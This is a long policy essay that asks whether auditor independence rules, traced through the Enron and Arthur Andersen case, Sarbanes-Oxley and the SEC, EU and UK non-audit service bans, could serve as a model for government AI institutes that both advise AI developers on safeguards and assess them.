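# Auditor independence rules on non-audit services as a model for government AI institutes

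## What auditors and AI institutes do, and why they are compared

Auditor independence rules are the laws and professional codes that keep a company's auditors free of ties that could bias their check of its accounts. The best-known US rule bars an accounting firm from selling certain other services to a company whose accounts it audits. Congress wrote this ban in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Since late 2023 the British and American governments have run institutes that test advanced AI models. These institutes help AI companies strengthen the protections on their models, and they also assess the same companies' models and protections. The audit rule addresses a similar combination of helping and assessing the same company. Whether the concern about bias should extend to AI institutes depends on how closely their work resembles auditing.

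### Audits, and the other work accounting firms do

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, the published record of what it earned, owns and owes. In an audit, an outside accountant examines those statements and gives a written opinion on whether they fairly present the company's position under the accounting standards. US companies with publicly traded shares must file audited statements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. According to the SEC's *All About Auditors* (2002), the auditor first learns how the company's internal controls work, then inspects books and records, watches procedures, asks questions and seeks confirmations, for example from the company's bank. If the evidence does not support the statements, the auditor must make the company change them or decline to issue the standard report.

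The auditor aims for a high level of certainty that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to matter, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2025) from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created to oversee auditors. The auditor's opinion is not a guarantee, but people who will never see the company's books rely on it. Investors use it when deciding whether to buy or sell shares, banks when deciding whether to lend, and other businesses when dealing with the company. They cannot check the accounts themselves, so they want more than the managers' word.

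A company hires and pays its own auditor, but the managers of a listed company may not choose it. Under the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), a committee of the board appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. Committee members may take no consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. The SEC reasoned that managers face pressure for good short-term results. The committee puts some distance between the auditor and the people who prepare the accounts, although the company still pays for the audit.

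A non-audit service is any work an accounting firm does for a company other than auditing or reviewing its accounts, such as bookkeeping. Suppose a firm keeps a company's ledger and records a January order as a December sale, which makes the year look better than it was. If the same firm then audits that year, its auditors are checking their colleagues' work. They may share the misunderstanding that caused the error, or they may spot it and have to tell the client that their own firm made it. The rules in the SEC's *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence* (2003) bar a firm from auditing its own bookkeeping, but it may still sell an audit client tax advice and other services that are not barred once the client's audit committee approves.

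Auditors may give advice that comes out of the audit. An auditor who tests a company's internal controls (say, a requirement that two people sign every large payment) and finds them weak may recommend improvements. The SEC treats this as part of the auditor's job. But the rules prohibit the auditor from taking over the company's internal audit of those controls.

### What the AI institutes do

A government AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three had a technical focus, a remit limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. In 2024 the UK institute had around £100 million of public money and dozens of researchers, while the US one had $10 million and about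 a dozen staff.

The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. That year the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and took on new priorities, according to SSTI, a US organisation that follows science and technology policy. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By then the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, though some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

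An institute without regulatory powers cannot order a developer (a company that builds AI models) to hand over a model, and it cannot stop a release. The UK government also said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that its institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Institutes therefore get access to models by agreement. The US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute, since renamed CAISI, later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With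 Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The newer agreements cover testing before release, assessments after it and some security research, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate partly because they could face firmer enforcement if they refused, so their consent may not be entirely free.

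The institute tests models before their public release so that developers have time to fix any problems it finds. Some of these tests concern safeguards, which are a developer's protections against misuse of its model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon or a monitor that flags suspicious accounts. Testers red-team a safeguard, meaning they attack it to find weaknesses before malicious users do. The UK government planned automated and manual attacks on whole systems, along with closer examination of individual safeguard components. It named "best practices in auditing" among the kinds of expertise it would draw on.

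The UK institute's remit included help for developers from the start. In the same passage, the UK government paired the study of safeguards' limits with research into "potential mitigations" for them. The US institute's current remit combines both jobs in a single line. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST tasks the institute with developing guidelines to "measure and improve the security of SI systems" (SI means super intelligence). NIST also makes it industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research.

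### The question the comparison raises

An AI institute's assessment, meaning a finding about a model or safeguard that someone other than the developer relies on, is valuable for much the same reason as an auditor's opinion. Managers write a company's accounts, and investors want an outsider to check them. AI developers likewise test their own models. In 2023 the UK government pointed out that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, where neither governments nor anyone else could verify the results. It proposed external evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" as the remedy. The counterpart of a non-audit service would be the institute's advisory work, which means helping a developer improve its safeguards or its methods of judging risk.

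Suppose a developer builds a filter, and an institute red-teams it and gets past it. The institute's staff explain the weakness, suggest a redesign and try out new versions with the developer's engineers, much as the UK and US institutes did with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. The institute then reports that the filter now resists attack. Should others rely on that report, such as a minister deciding whether to legislate, a hospital deciding whether to use the model, or another government with no institute of its own?

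This question is narrower than whether institutes should help developers. The institute's help may greatly improve the filter and still leave its report on the filter open to doubt. If the institute reports that the repaired filter still fails, readers have little reason to suspect flattery, because the finding reflects badly on the institute's own advice. The doubt applies mainly to favourable findings, and to weaknesses that go unreported because nobody looked for them.

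The line between assessment and advice is less clear for red teaming than for bookkeeping. When a red team describes the attack that beat a filter, it reports a weakness, as an auditor of internal controls may do, but it also tells the developer a good deal about how to fix it. Assessment becomes advisory work somewhere between that description and a joint redesign, but it is not obvious where.

Writers on AI governance already borrow from audit rules, mostly in proposals for private firms that would evaluate developers' models. Applying the rules to a government body goes further than most of these proposals, and the comparison needs testing before anyone relies on it.

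### Independence in fact and in appearance

Audit law distinguishes independence in fact, which is the assessor's actual freedom from bias, from independence in appearance, which is whether a reasonable, informed outsider would believe in that freedom. US auditors need both. Under the rule as SEC (2021) sets it out, the regulator will not recognise an accountant as independent if the accountant is incapable of "objective and impartial judgment" on the audit, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude so. A later text of the rule, the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, keeps the phrase "in fact and in appearance".

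The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics for the profession worldwide. Under the code, the outsider in this test need not be an accountant but must know enough to judge the accountant's conclusions impartially (IESBA, 2025). The outsider weighs everything the accountant knew or could reasonably have known. Neither a rumour of bias nor the accountant's sincere belief in their own fairness would settle the matter.

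Testers' actual impartiality can differ from how impartial they appear. Testers might judge a filter they helped design with complete detachment, and outsiders would still have good reason to doubt them. Other testers might have no visible tie to a developer but privately hope for a job there. Outsiders cannot inspect a tester's state of mind, so readers deciding whether to believe a published assessment have to consider who did the testing, what they had done for the developer before, and what they stood to gain.

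The real reader of a report knows less than the imaginary investor, who by definition knows all the relevant facts. If neither the institute nor the developer discloses the advisory work, the report can look independent only because the reader doesn't know about that earlier work.

### Self-interest, self-review and familiarity

Accountants' codes also sort threats to independence by cause. IESBA lists five. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which writes standards for audits of public bodies, lists seven in *Independence*. Its standards cover auditors who work inside government as well as private firms, which is some reason to think the ideas do not depend on a private firm earning a fee. The codes call the steps that reduce these threats "safeguards", but that word already has another meaning in AI, so "independence measure" is a better name for a ban, a separate team or a disclosure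 that protects an assessor's judgement.

Self-interest, self-review and familiarity are the three threats most relevant to an institute that both advises and assesses. They need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not address the others. For example, an institute that takes no money from developers removes one kind of self-interest, but it can still end up reviewing its own advice.

Self-interest arises when an auditor or institute stands to gain from a favourable finding. The gain can be money, as when an accounting firm depends too heavily on one client's fees. It can also be a job, and GAO counts the case of an audit team member who is negotiating for one with the audited body. For an institute, the most obvious gain is access to models. An institute that needs a developer's goodwill to see its next model risks losing that access if it embarrasses the developer over the current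 one.

Self-review means judging work that one did or shaped oneself. In one of GAO's examples, which is close to the case of the repaired filter, an audit organisation designs or installs a management system and then reports on how well it operates. The problem can arise even if nobody wants a particular answer, because a tester who overlooked a line of attack while helping to design a filter may well overlook it again, for the same reason, while testing the filter. If an audit organisation does find a significant error in its own earlier work, GAO classes the case as self-interest instead, presumably because the organisation can now see the problem and has a motive to play it down.

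Assigning the test to a colleague may not avoid self-review, because IESBA's definition also covers work by anyone else in the same firm or employing organisation. GAO likewise treats the offices and units of an audit organisation as one body.

Familiarity is the sympathy that grows out of a long or close relationship. IESBA's concern is that an accountant will become too sympathetic to a client's interests, or "too accepting of their work". A tester who has spent months on calls with a developer's engineers may come to trust their explanations and stop checking them. Years of ordinary testing would have this effect even without advisory work, but solving problems together probably speeds it up. Critics raised a similar concern within a year of the first institutes' founding. Araujo and colleagues recorded their worry that the institutes' close, productive relationship with industry might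 affect the institutes' impartiality.

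## Enron, Arthur Andersen and how the ban came about

The SEC tried to restrict non-audit services a year before Enron failed, for reasons that did not depend on any one scandal. Enron is still the usual argument for the ban on those services, because Arthur Andersen advised the company on deals and then audited them. But the facts of the case support more than one explanation of why the audit went wrong.

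### The fight over consulting in 2000

According to the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which explained its final rule of November 2000, the five biggest accounting firms earned more than $15 billion from management advice and similar services in the US in 1999. That was about half their revenue, up from 13% in 1981. Most of the money came from companies whose accounts the firms did not audit. Almost three quarters of their listed audit clients bought no such advice from them, and the rest supplied about 10% of the firms' revenue. But the share of audit clients that paid their auditor more for advice than for the audit rose to 4.6% in 1999, after staying at or below 1.5% until 1997.

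The SEC also heard that some firms were selling audits cheaply, even at a loss, to win consulting work. The accountants' professional body had published a guide called *Make Audits Pay*, which taught auditors to become "business advisers" and described such an adviser as "a client advocate". An auditor who hopes to win consulting contracts from a company's managers has a reason not to upset them over the accounts.

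Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993, first tried to persuade all five firms to sell their consulting arms, according to a critical account from the Cato Institute. When that failed, he turned to rulemaking. The SEC's proposal of June 2000, also titled *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000), would have stopped auditors from designing or installing computer systems that produced significant figures for a client's financial statements. An auditor whose system generated wrong data would have had to report on its own work. The proposal would also have stopped auditors from taking over most of a client's internal audit. Levitt told Congress that the proposal named ten services and that existing rules already prohibited most of them (SEC, 2000). The dispute was mainly over the new bans, especially the one on computer systems, where the large contracts were.

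Two of the five firms, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Ernst & Young, offered to work with the SEC, and PwC (2000) said it would support an amended version of the rule. In the Frontline interview *Arthur Levitt* (2002), Levitt said the other three, KPMG, Deloitte and Andersen, announced at a private meeting that they were "going to war". He also said that the industry hired seven lobbying firms and that members of Congress warned him the SEC could lose its funding if it went ahead. Levitt was a party to the fight and gave the interview after Enron had made him look right, so his account may be slanted, but some of the pressure is documented. In April 2000 the leaders of the House Commerce Committee (2000) sent him a list of questions and raised the prospect of hearings on his oversight of the profession. Levitt named Representative Mike Oxley as one of the signatories. Senator Paul Sarbanes also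 wrote to question the proposal, according to Capital News Service's *Mikulski, Sarbanes Sent Letters Questioning Restrictions on Accounting Firms* (2002). So did Kenneth Lay, the chairman of Enron, who told Levitt that Andersen's consulting was very important to his company.

Some of the opposition came from outside the firms whose income was at stake. FEI (2000), an association of corporate finance executives, said it shared the SEC's aim but thought the measures went much further than necessary. Other critics pointed out that nobody had shown that consulting made audits worse. Both sides could cite surveys. In one, 91% of investors thought audited statements were credible, while in another, 94% of analysts with an opinion thought large non-audit fees were likely to compromise an auditor.

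The SEC replied that proof of this kind would almost never exist. Nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind, and a biased judgement on a borderline question may never lead to a public scandal. The SEC called its rules "prophylactic", meaning they should prevent harm before anyone could demonstrate it. The head of one accounting firm had suggested waiting for "a train wreck or a stockmarket crash", and the SEC answered that its job was to prevent such disasters.

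A second objection matters more for judging Enron. Critics said that companies already pay their auditors, so a conflict of interest already existed and consulting added no new kind of conflict. Congress knew this in 1933, when it considered using government auditors and chose private ones. During those hearings, Senator Barkley asked the head of the New York accountants' society who audited the auditors, and was told "Our conscience." The SEC did not deny the conflict, but argued that Congress had accepted only the unavoidable minimum and that this did not justify allowing more.

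In the end Levitt compromised. The commissioners adopted the final rule on 15 November 2000, according to Baker's *SEC Adopts Auditor Independence Rule Amendments*. It let auditors keep designing financial computer systems as long as the client's managers made the management decisions and judged the results themselves. An auditor could do up to 40% of a client's internal audit of its accounting controls and financial systems, and more if the client had less than $200 million in assets. The rule replaced the outright bans with a requirement that companies publish what they paid their auditor for the audit, for computer systems and for other work. Levitt told Frontline that he would not have accepted these terms without the threats from Congress.

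### Andersen's work for Enron

The new disclosure rule took effect in February 2001, in time for Enron's next annual statement to shareholders. Enron reported paying Andersen about $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other work, a total of about $1 million a week. The $27 million covers everything outside the audit, including tax advice, so it overstates consulting in the ordinary sense.

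Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion, but published estimates put them at between a quarter and a little over a third of what its Houston office earned from listed companies. Levitt thought that Enron was probably the only account of the senior Andersen partner there. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, could therefore lose far more from a quarrel with Enron than his firm could.

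During the 1990s Andersen, Enron's outside auditor, also took over much of the company's internal audit, which checks the company's own controls. Andersen then had to decide how far its outside audit could rely on those controls. In June 2000 the SEC proposed to ban firms from doing both jobs for the same client, but in November it agreed to limit the practice instead.

Andersen also gave paid advice on the partnerships that brought Enron down. Enron's board set up a committee under William Powers, a law school dean, to investigate them. Its *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) explained that the partnerships relied on an accounting rule that let a company leave a separate entity's debts off its own books. To qualify, an independent owner had to control the entity, put in real money worth at least 3% of its assets, and keep that money at risk throughout. Enron used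 entities that did not meet this test. An Enron employee managed one of them, Chewco. Others belonged to a group called LJM, which Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, created and ran while he was supposed to be looking after Enron's interests in the same deals.

Powers and colleagues found that Andersen advised Enron on structuring nearly all of these transactions and was heavily involved in deciding how to account for them. Andersen then audited the accounts that contained the results. Enron's records showed that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on LJM and Chewco, on top of its regular audit fees.

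By early 2001 some of Andersen's partners were worried. On 5 February they met to discuss Enron, including whether to keep it as a client. According to a partner's e-mail about the meeting, which became public during the congressional inquiries, they decided to keep it. They thought Enron's fees could conceivably reach $100 million a year, and concluded that the size of the fees mattered less than the kind of work Enron was paying for. They also reportedly decided to suggest that Enron's board form a special committee to check whether the LJM deals were fair.

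Duncan and another partner from that meeting met with the board's audit committee a week later. According to the Powers report, excerpted in Baird and Picker's course reader *Enron* (2002), there is no evidence that either man passed on the concerns. Duncan instead told the directors that the audit had found "no material weaknesses". The investigators had limited access to Andersen's papers, and Andersen would not let them interview its staff, so they never heard the partners' explanation.

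Within weeks Andersen removed Carl Bass from its work on Enron. Bass belonged to the Professional Standards Group, a central team that ruled on difficult accounting questions, and he had objected to several of Enron's accounting treatments. Internal e-mails that congressional investigators obtained in 2002 connected his removal to complaints from Enron. Central review was supposed to protect the firm from a local office that had grown too close to its client, but Enron seems to have had some say over who did the reviewing.

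### Collapse, prosecution and the 2002 Act

On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a $544 million charge against its earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, both connected with an LJM partnership. In November it restated its accounts back to 1997, which cut its reported 1999 profit of $893 million by $248 million and added $628 million to its debt for 2000. Powers and colleagues believed that other deals with the partnerships had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion more between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month after the restatement.

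Meanwhile Andersen's staff had been shredding documents. On 9 October one of the firm's lawyers, Nancy Temple, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable", according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen for Destroying Documents*. Three days later she advised the Houston partners by e-mail to follow the firm's document retention policy, which called for destroying papers that did not belong in the permanent file. Over the next four weeks staff destroyed more than two tons of paper, according to the ABA Journal's *Of Motives and Memos*. They stopped only when the SEC's subpoena arrived in November.

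A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies that summer. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the trial judge had misdirected the jury. Her instructions allowed jurors to convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed its conduct was lawful" (opinion quoted in Cooley's *Never Too Late?*), and did not require them to connect the shredding to any particular proceeding. The ruling did not settle whether Andersen's people had acted with criminal intent, and it came too late to revive the firm, as Hasnas observed in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*.

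Prosecutors charged Andersen with destroying documents, never with an offence in the audits. The conviction is therefore poor evidence that consulting corrupted the audits, and its reversal did not clear Andersen's auditors of poor or biased work.

Congress acted without waiting for the courts. Several committees held hearings on Enron in the first half of 2002, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) told members in July that one important question was whether extensive consulting had compromised Andersen's independence. By then the House had passed one reform bill and a Senate committee had approved another. Resistance to a strict law faded after the telecoms company WorldCom, also an Andersen client, admitted in late June to an accounting fraud of nearly $4 billion. The final bill passed with no votes against it in the Senate and only three in the House.

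President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002. It is named after two legislators who had questioned Levitt's proposal two years earlier, and it banned auditors from providing their audit clients with the two services on which he had given way, financial computer systems and internal audit.

### Whether consulting caused the audit failure

Senators had asked Levitt for a "smoking gun" in 2000, and after the collapse he told them that it had exploded and the explosion was Enron. Even leaving fraud aside, he said, combining consulting with auditing had "clearly compromised" the audit.

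Removing the consulting fees might not have improved Andersen's audit of Enron. Without that $27 million, Andersen would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees from one client. Its Houston office would still have relied heavily on Enron, and Duncan would still have faced the loss of his main account. In 2000 the SEC had cited studies suggesting that a partner and his office may gain more by giving in to a client than they risk, because they keep the income while the whole firm shares the damage to its reputation. That reasoning also applies to audit fees. The meeting of February 2001 and the removal of Bass fit it too, since both look like the behaviour of a firm anxious to keep a large client, whatever the client was paying for.

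Consulting fees give managers a way to pressure auditors that audit fees do not. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must announce it, and investors will ask why, but its managers can quietly cut a consulting contract or promise a bigger one. John Coffee, a law professor, testified to the SEC in 2000 that auditors now had more to gain from advisory work that managers could give or withhold, and less to fear from lawsuits. These incentives are a good reason to treat a dollar of consulting fees as more dangerous than a dollar of audit fees, but they do not establish that Enron's managers ever used consulting fees to pressure Andersen.

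The better evidence against Andersen concerns self-review. Enron paid Andersen $5.7 million for advice on LJM and Chewco, a small part of what it paid the firm over those years, but the advice meant that Andersen was judging structures it had helped to design. Powers and colleagues thought the accounting for Chewco and the first LJM partnership was "clearly wrong", apparently because of mistakes in the structuring or in basic accounting. If the mistakes were partly Andersen's, its auditors were badly placed to catch or admit them. This part of the case is also the most relevant to AI institutes, because self-review can be a problem even when no fee is paid.

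Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that Enron had withheld a side agreement about Chewco's outside investment. If so, a firm with no advisory role might have missed the same problem. Advice on how to account for a planned deal was also not among the ten services that Levitt proposed to ban in June 2000. The SEC's general principle against auditing one's own work might have covered such advice, but auditors routinely tell clients how they would treat a transaction, and it is hard to see how they could avoid it. The proposal would have ended most of Andersen's internal audit work for Enron, but it might still have allowed the advice on the partnerships.

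Andersen was also only one of several checks that failed. Enron's directors allowed Fastow to do business with his own employer, then reviewed the transactions in sessions of ten to fifteen minutes. Powers and colleagues also blamed Andersen, concluding that it "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities" in the audits (quoted in CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report*, 2002). But they wrote for Enron's own board, and one of the three, Herbert Winokur, was a long-serving director who had chaired its finance committee (he took no part in the findings on the board's conduct). They also said they had not investigated the causes of the bankruptcy. Their report supports the claim that Andersen audited badly after giving advice, but does not establish that the advice caused the bad audits.

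The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* lists accounting failures from 1997 to 2001 at companies including Waste Management, Sunbeam and Rite Aid, and each of the big five firms had audited at least one of the companies involved. That makes it hard to blame everything on a rotten culture at Andersen. But all five firms sold consulting and all five had clients they could not afford to lose, so these failures, like the one at Enron, could be explained by the consulting or by the fear of losing a client. Separating the two explanations requires comparing many companies, some that bought other services from their auditor and some that did not.

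Someone who doubts that consulting caused Enron's audit failure can still support the ban, because the SEC's case in 2000 did not rest on a proven failure. The SEC compared demanding such proof to asking that every breach of a fire code end in a catastrophic fire. But this preventive reasoning does not establish how far a ban should go. The SEC conceded that banning all non-audit services would give the greatest assurance of independence, but it declined to do so and said that finding the dangerous cases was "more a matter of informed judgment than measurement".

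## What the rule forbids and how to apply it

Congress decided much of this itself in 2002. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act names eight kinds of service that an accounting firm may not provide to a listed company while auditing it. A ninth category covers any other service that the PCAOB, the audit oversight board, chooses to prohibit by regulation. The SEC defined the services in detail in its auditor independence rule, Rule 2-01, and explained the definitions in its release *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003).

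### The barred services and the four principles

A firm may still design accounting software for any company whose accounts it does not audit.

| Service | What the auditor may not do for an audit client | Exception if the audit will not examine the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Keep the accounting records, prepare the financial statements or create the data behind them | Yes |
| Financial information systems | Design, install or run systems that produce significant figures for the accounts | Yes |
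| Appraisals and valuations | Put a value on assets or debts, or give an opinion that the price in a deal is fair | Yes |
| Actuarial services | Calculate amounts in the accounts that depend on future risks, such as an insurer's reserves for claims | Yes |
| Internal audit | Take over the company's own checks on its accounting controls, financial systems or statements | Yes |
| Management and human resources | Act as a director or employee, make or supervise decisions, or recruit and vet managers | No |
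| Broking, investment advice and investment banking | Promote the client's shares, make its investment decisions or hold its assets | No |
| Legal and expert services | Do work that only a qualified lawyer may do, or give expert opinions to support the client in a legal or regulatory dispute | No |

A service can be missing from this list and still cost an auditor its independence. For such cases, Rule 2-01 directs the SEC to look first at whether the service does any of four things:

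- creates a mutual or conflicting interest between the auditor and the client;
- puts the auditor in the position of auditing its own work;
- makes the auditor act as the client's management or employee;
- makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

The rule prohibits fees that depend on the result, because they give the auditor and the client a shared interest. If an auditor were paid a fifth of whatever its advice saved the client, both would gain from a higher savings figure. The rule also bans auditors from recruiting managers for a client, partly because a firm that chose the finance chief may be slow to report that the chief is doing badly. It bans legal work because a lawyer has a duty to advocate for the client, and the SEC has long held that nobody can do that zealously and also judge the client's accounts impartially.

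The four principles are only "general guidance", in the words of the rule. The final test is the general standard, which is the judgement of a reasonable and fully informed investor. A firm that checks its contract only against the table has applied just part of the rule.

### Whether the audit will examine the results

An auditor may provide the first five services in the table only if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not examine their results. Suppose a client asks its audit firm to value a warehouse. If the figure will go into the client's balance sheet, the firm's auditors will have to test it, so the firm may not do the valuation. If the client needs the figure only for a tax calculation, the firm may do it.

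The SEC tightened this test before adopting it. The draft would have barred bookkeeping, valuations and actuarial work when the audit was "reasonably likely" to cover the results. The final version bars this work unless the firm has grounds for concluding that the audit will not cover the results.

Computer systems can be hard to classify. The SEC's example of forbidden work is designing or implementing an integrated business system that supplies the data for a client's financial reports. An audit firm may work on a system with no connection to the client's accounts or accounting records if the audit committee approves. The rule also bars work on systems that generate information "significant" to the accounts, meaning information that is reasonably likely to be material. Until the accounts exist, nobody can be sure what will be material, so the firm and the client have to judge by the kind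 of information the system will produce.

A firm cannot get around the test by giving the design job to a different team, because Rule 2-01 defines an accounting firm to include all its departments, subsidiaries and associated entities, including those abroad. The ban covers both the period that the accounts describe and the audit engagement itself, so a firm cannot install a client's accounting system in March, end the contract in June and audit that year's accounts the following winter.

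### Reporting a weakness and designing the repair

The SEC lets auditors recommend improvements to a client's controls because it thought these recommendations improved financial reporting and audits. It called designing and installing controls "fundamentally different" from understanding and testing them, because a designer makes decisions that belong to management.

The rule allows an auditor to recommend a fix for a weakness in a company's controls, and to test the fix later, if the company designs and builds it. Suppose a company requires a second manager to approve any payment above $50,000. Its auditor samples the year's payments and finds that staff have been splitting large invoices into smaller ones so that one signature is enough. The auditor reports this to the audit committee and recommends that the payment software add up invoices from the same supplier before applying the limit.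 The company's managers accept the idea, decide how many days of invoices to add up, and have their own programmers build the new control. The auditor tests it the following year.

Now suppose the managers ask the accounting firm to fix the problem. The firm's consultants choose a period of 30 days, rewrite the approval policy and set up the software. An employee who spaces the invoices 31 days apart can still get past the control. The firm's auditors might miss that weakness or hesitate to report it, as they might with an error in their colleagues' bookkeeping. The firm has made management's decision and would be auditing its own work, so it is no longer independent.

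The auditor who only recommended the repair is also partly reviewing its own idea, because it suggested adding up the invoices. The SEC allows that much self-review. It looks at who makes the decisions and who builds the control, and sets no explicit limit on how detailed a recommendation may be. An auditor could write a specification so complete that the managers only had to sign it. Anyone applying the rule would then have to use the general standard to judge whether the managers had really decided anything.

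The SEC makes a similar distinction elsewhere in the rule. An auditor may help a client understand the methods and assumptions behind an actuarial estimate but may not produce the estimate. An auditor may also comment on the controls in a new system while another company is building it.

In September 2019, the SEC found that PwC had exercised decision-making authority over the design and installation of software connected with an audit client's financial reporting. It also found that, in engagements for 15 clients, PwC had broken an oversight board rule on what auditors must tell audit committees about non-audit work. PwC paid more than $7.9 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

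### Approval, disclosure, rotation and cooling-off

The client's audit committee must still approve in advance any service that the rule does not bar. Tax work is the main example. Auditors may prepare a client's tax returns and provide tax planning and advice, but they may not represent the client in a tax court. The SEC also told committees to scrutinize any transaction that the auditor had recommended and that might have no business purpose except avoiding tax.

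The committee may approve each job separately or adopt a policy that describes the permitted services in detail, but it may not leave the decision to managers. An exception for small sums lets the committee approve work late if the company did not recognise it as a non-audit service when it hired the firm. The committee must still approve the work before the audit ends, and all such work in a year may total no more than 5% of what the company pays the firm. A company that pays its auditor $2 million could therefore use the exception for up to $100,000. The exception does not make a barred service legal.

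Companies must still publish what they pay their auditor, now divided into audit, audit-related, tax and other fees. These categories would have separated what Enron paid for tax advice from what it paid for consulting. Investors can see how much the auditor earns from non-audit work, but not what advice it gave or whether it later audited the results.

Under a separate provision, a firm loses its independence if an audit partner earns anything for selling the client any service other than audits and similar checks.

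Partner rotation limits how familiar auditors become with a client. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the quality of the work must leave an audit after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. Other senior partners on the audit may stay for seven years and must then stay away for two. The firm may keep the client indefinitely. Firms with fewer than five listed audit clients and fewer than ten partners can avoid rotation if the PCAOB reviews those audits at least every three years.

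The one-year cooling-off period applies when someone on the audit team moves to a job at the client with influence over its financial reporting, such as chief financial officer or director. The firm cannot audit the company if that person worked on the audit within the year before the current audit began. The rule covers the lead and reviewing partners regardless of how many hours they worked, and anyone else on the team who worked more than ten hours. The wait can be much longer than a year because a full annual audit cycle has to pass first. In an example from the SEC's release, the firm would lose its independence if someone who last worked on an audit on 24 March 2003 took such a job before 11 March 2005.

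An accounting firm may hire someone from a client, but that person may not take part in or be able to influence an audit of any period in which they worked for the client. The largest firms must also require staff to report job negotiations with an audit client. These firms must then take those staff off the audit at once and review the work they have already done on it.

### The European and British versions

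The European Union adopted its own list in Regulation 537/2014, which has applied since June 2016 to the auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. It resembles the American list but also bans most tax advice, although member states may allow some of it when the effect on the accounts is small. The EU also applies a longer look-back period to the design of internal controls and financial computer systems. A firm that did either for a company in one financial year may not audit the company's accounts for the next.

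The EU also caps what an auditor can earn from permitted services. Once an auditor has sold a client these services for three years in a row, its fees for them in the next year may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those three years. If the audit cost an average of €1 million a year, the auditor could earn at most €700,000 from other services. The cap reduces the auditor's financial interest in keeping the client happy, but it does little to prevent auditors from reviewing their own work.

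Britain kept the 70% cap after leaving the EU, but in 2020 it replaced its list of prohibited services with a list of those an auditor may provide to these companies. All other services are prohibited. A firm can therefore sell a new kind of service in Britain only if it is on the list, while in the US the firm must satisfy itself that the service is not on the prohibited list and does not violate the general standard.

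In 2020 the UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, also asked Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC to separate their audit practices from the rest of their businesses by June 2024. The firms did not have to split into separate companies, but each audit practice has its own board with a majority of independent members, and its partners' pay should reflect the audit practice's profits. This operational separation gives audit partners less reason to care about their colleagues' consulting sales, but the UK kept its restrictions on services as well. Even with a separate board and separate pay, an auditor could still have to audit a system that the same firm had designed.

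### The American rules since 2020

The SEC loosened Rule 2-01 in 2020, effective June 2021. The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* says the aim was to focus on relationships and services "more likely to pose threats" to an auditor's objectivity. Most of the changes concerned which companies and periods the rule covers. For example, when two companies have the same owner, a firm that audits one may now sell barred services to the other unless both are material to the owner. For US companies filing with the SEC for the first time, the auditor must now have complied for only one year, according to Seward & Kissel's *Securities and Exchange Commission Adopts Amendments to Auditor*.

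The SEC's changes to the rules kept the list of barred services and the general standard. Its statement on the changes, *Promoting an Effective Auditor Independence Framework*, described the rules as "far-reaching and restrictive" and added that they should be. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) objected that the SEC had ignored the more basic question of whether firms were complying with the existing rules.

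The rules may change further. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was considering new rules on auditors' conflicts of interest (cited in Sibayan, *SEC's Chief Accountant Discusses Audit Inspections, Conflict-of-Interest Rule Changes*, 2025). Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, has repeatedly denied that the aim is to weaken the rules. "Nothing could be further from the truth," he told a conference in June 2026 (quoted in Ho, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, 2026). He said the review was a response to private equity investment in accounting firms and the spread of AI, among other things.

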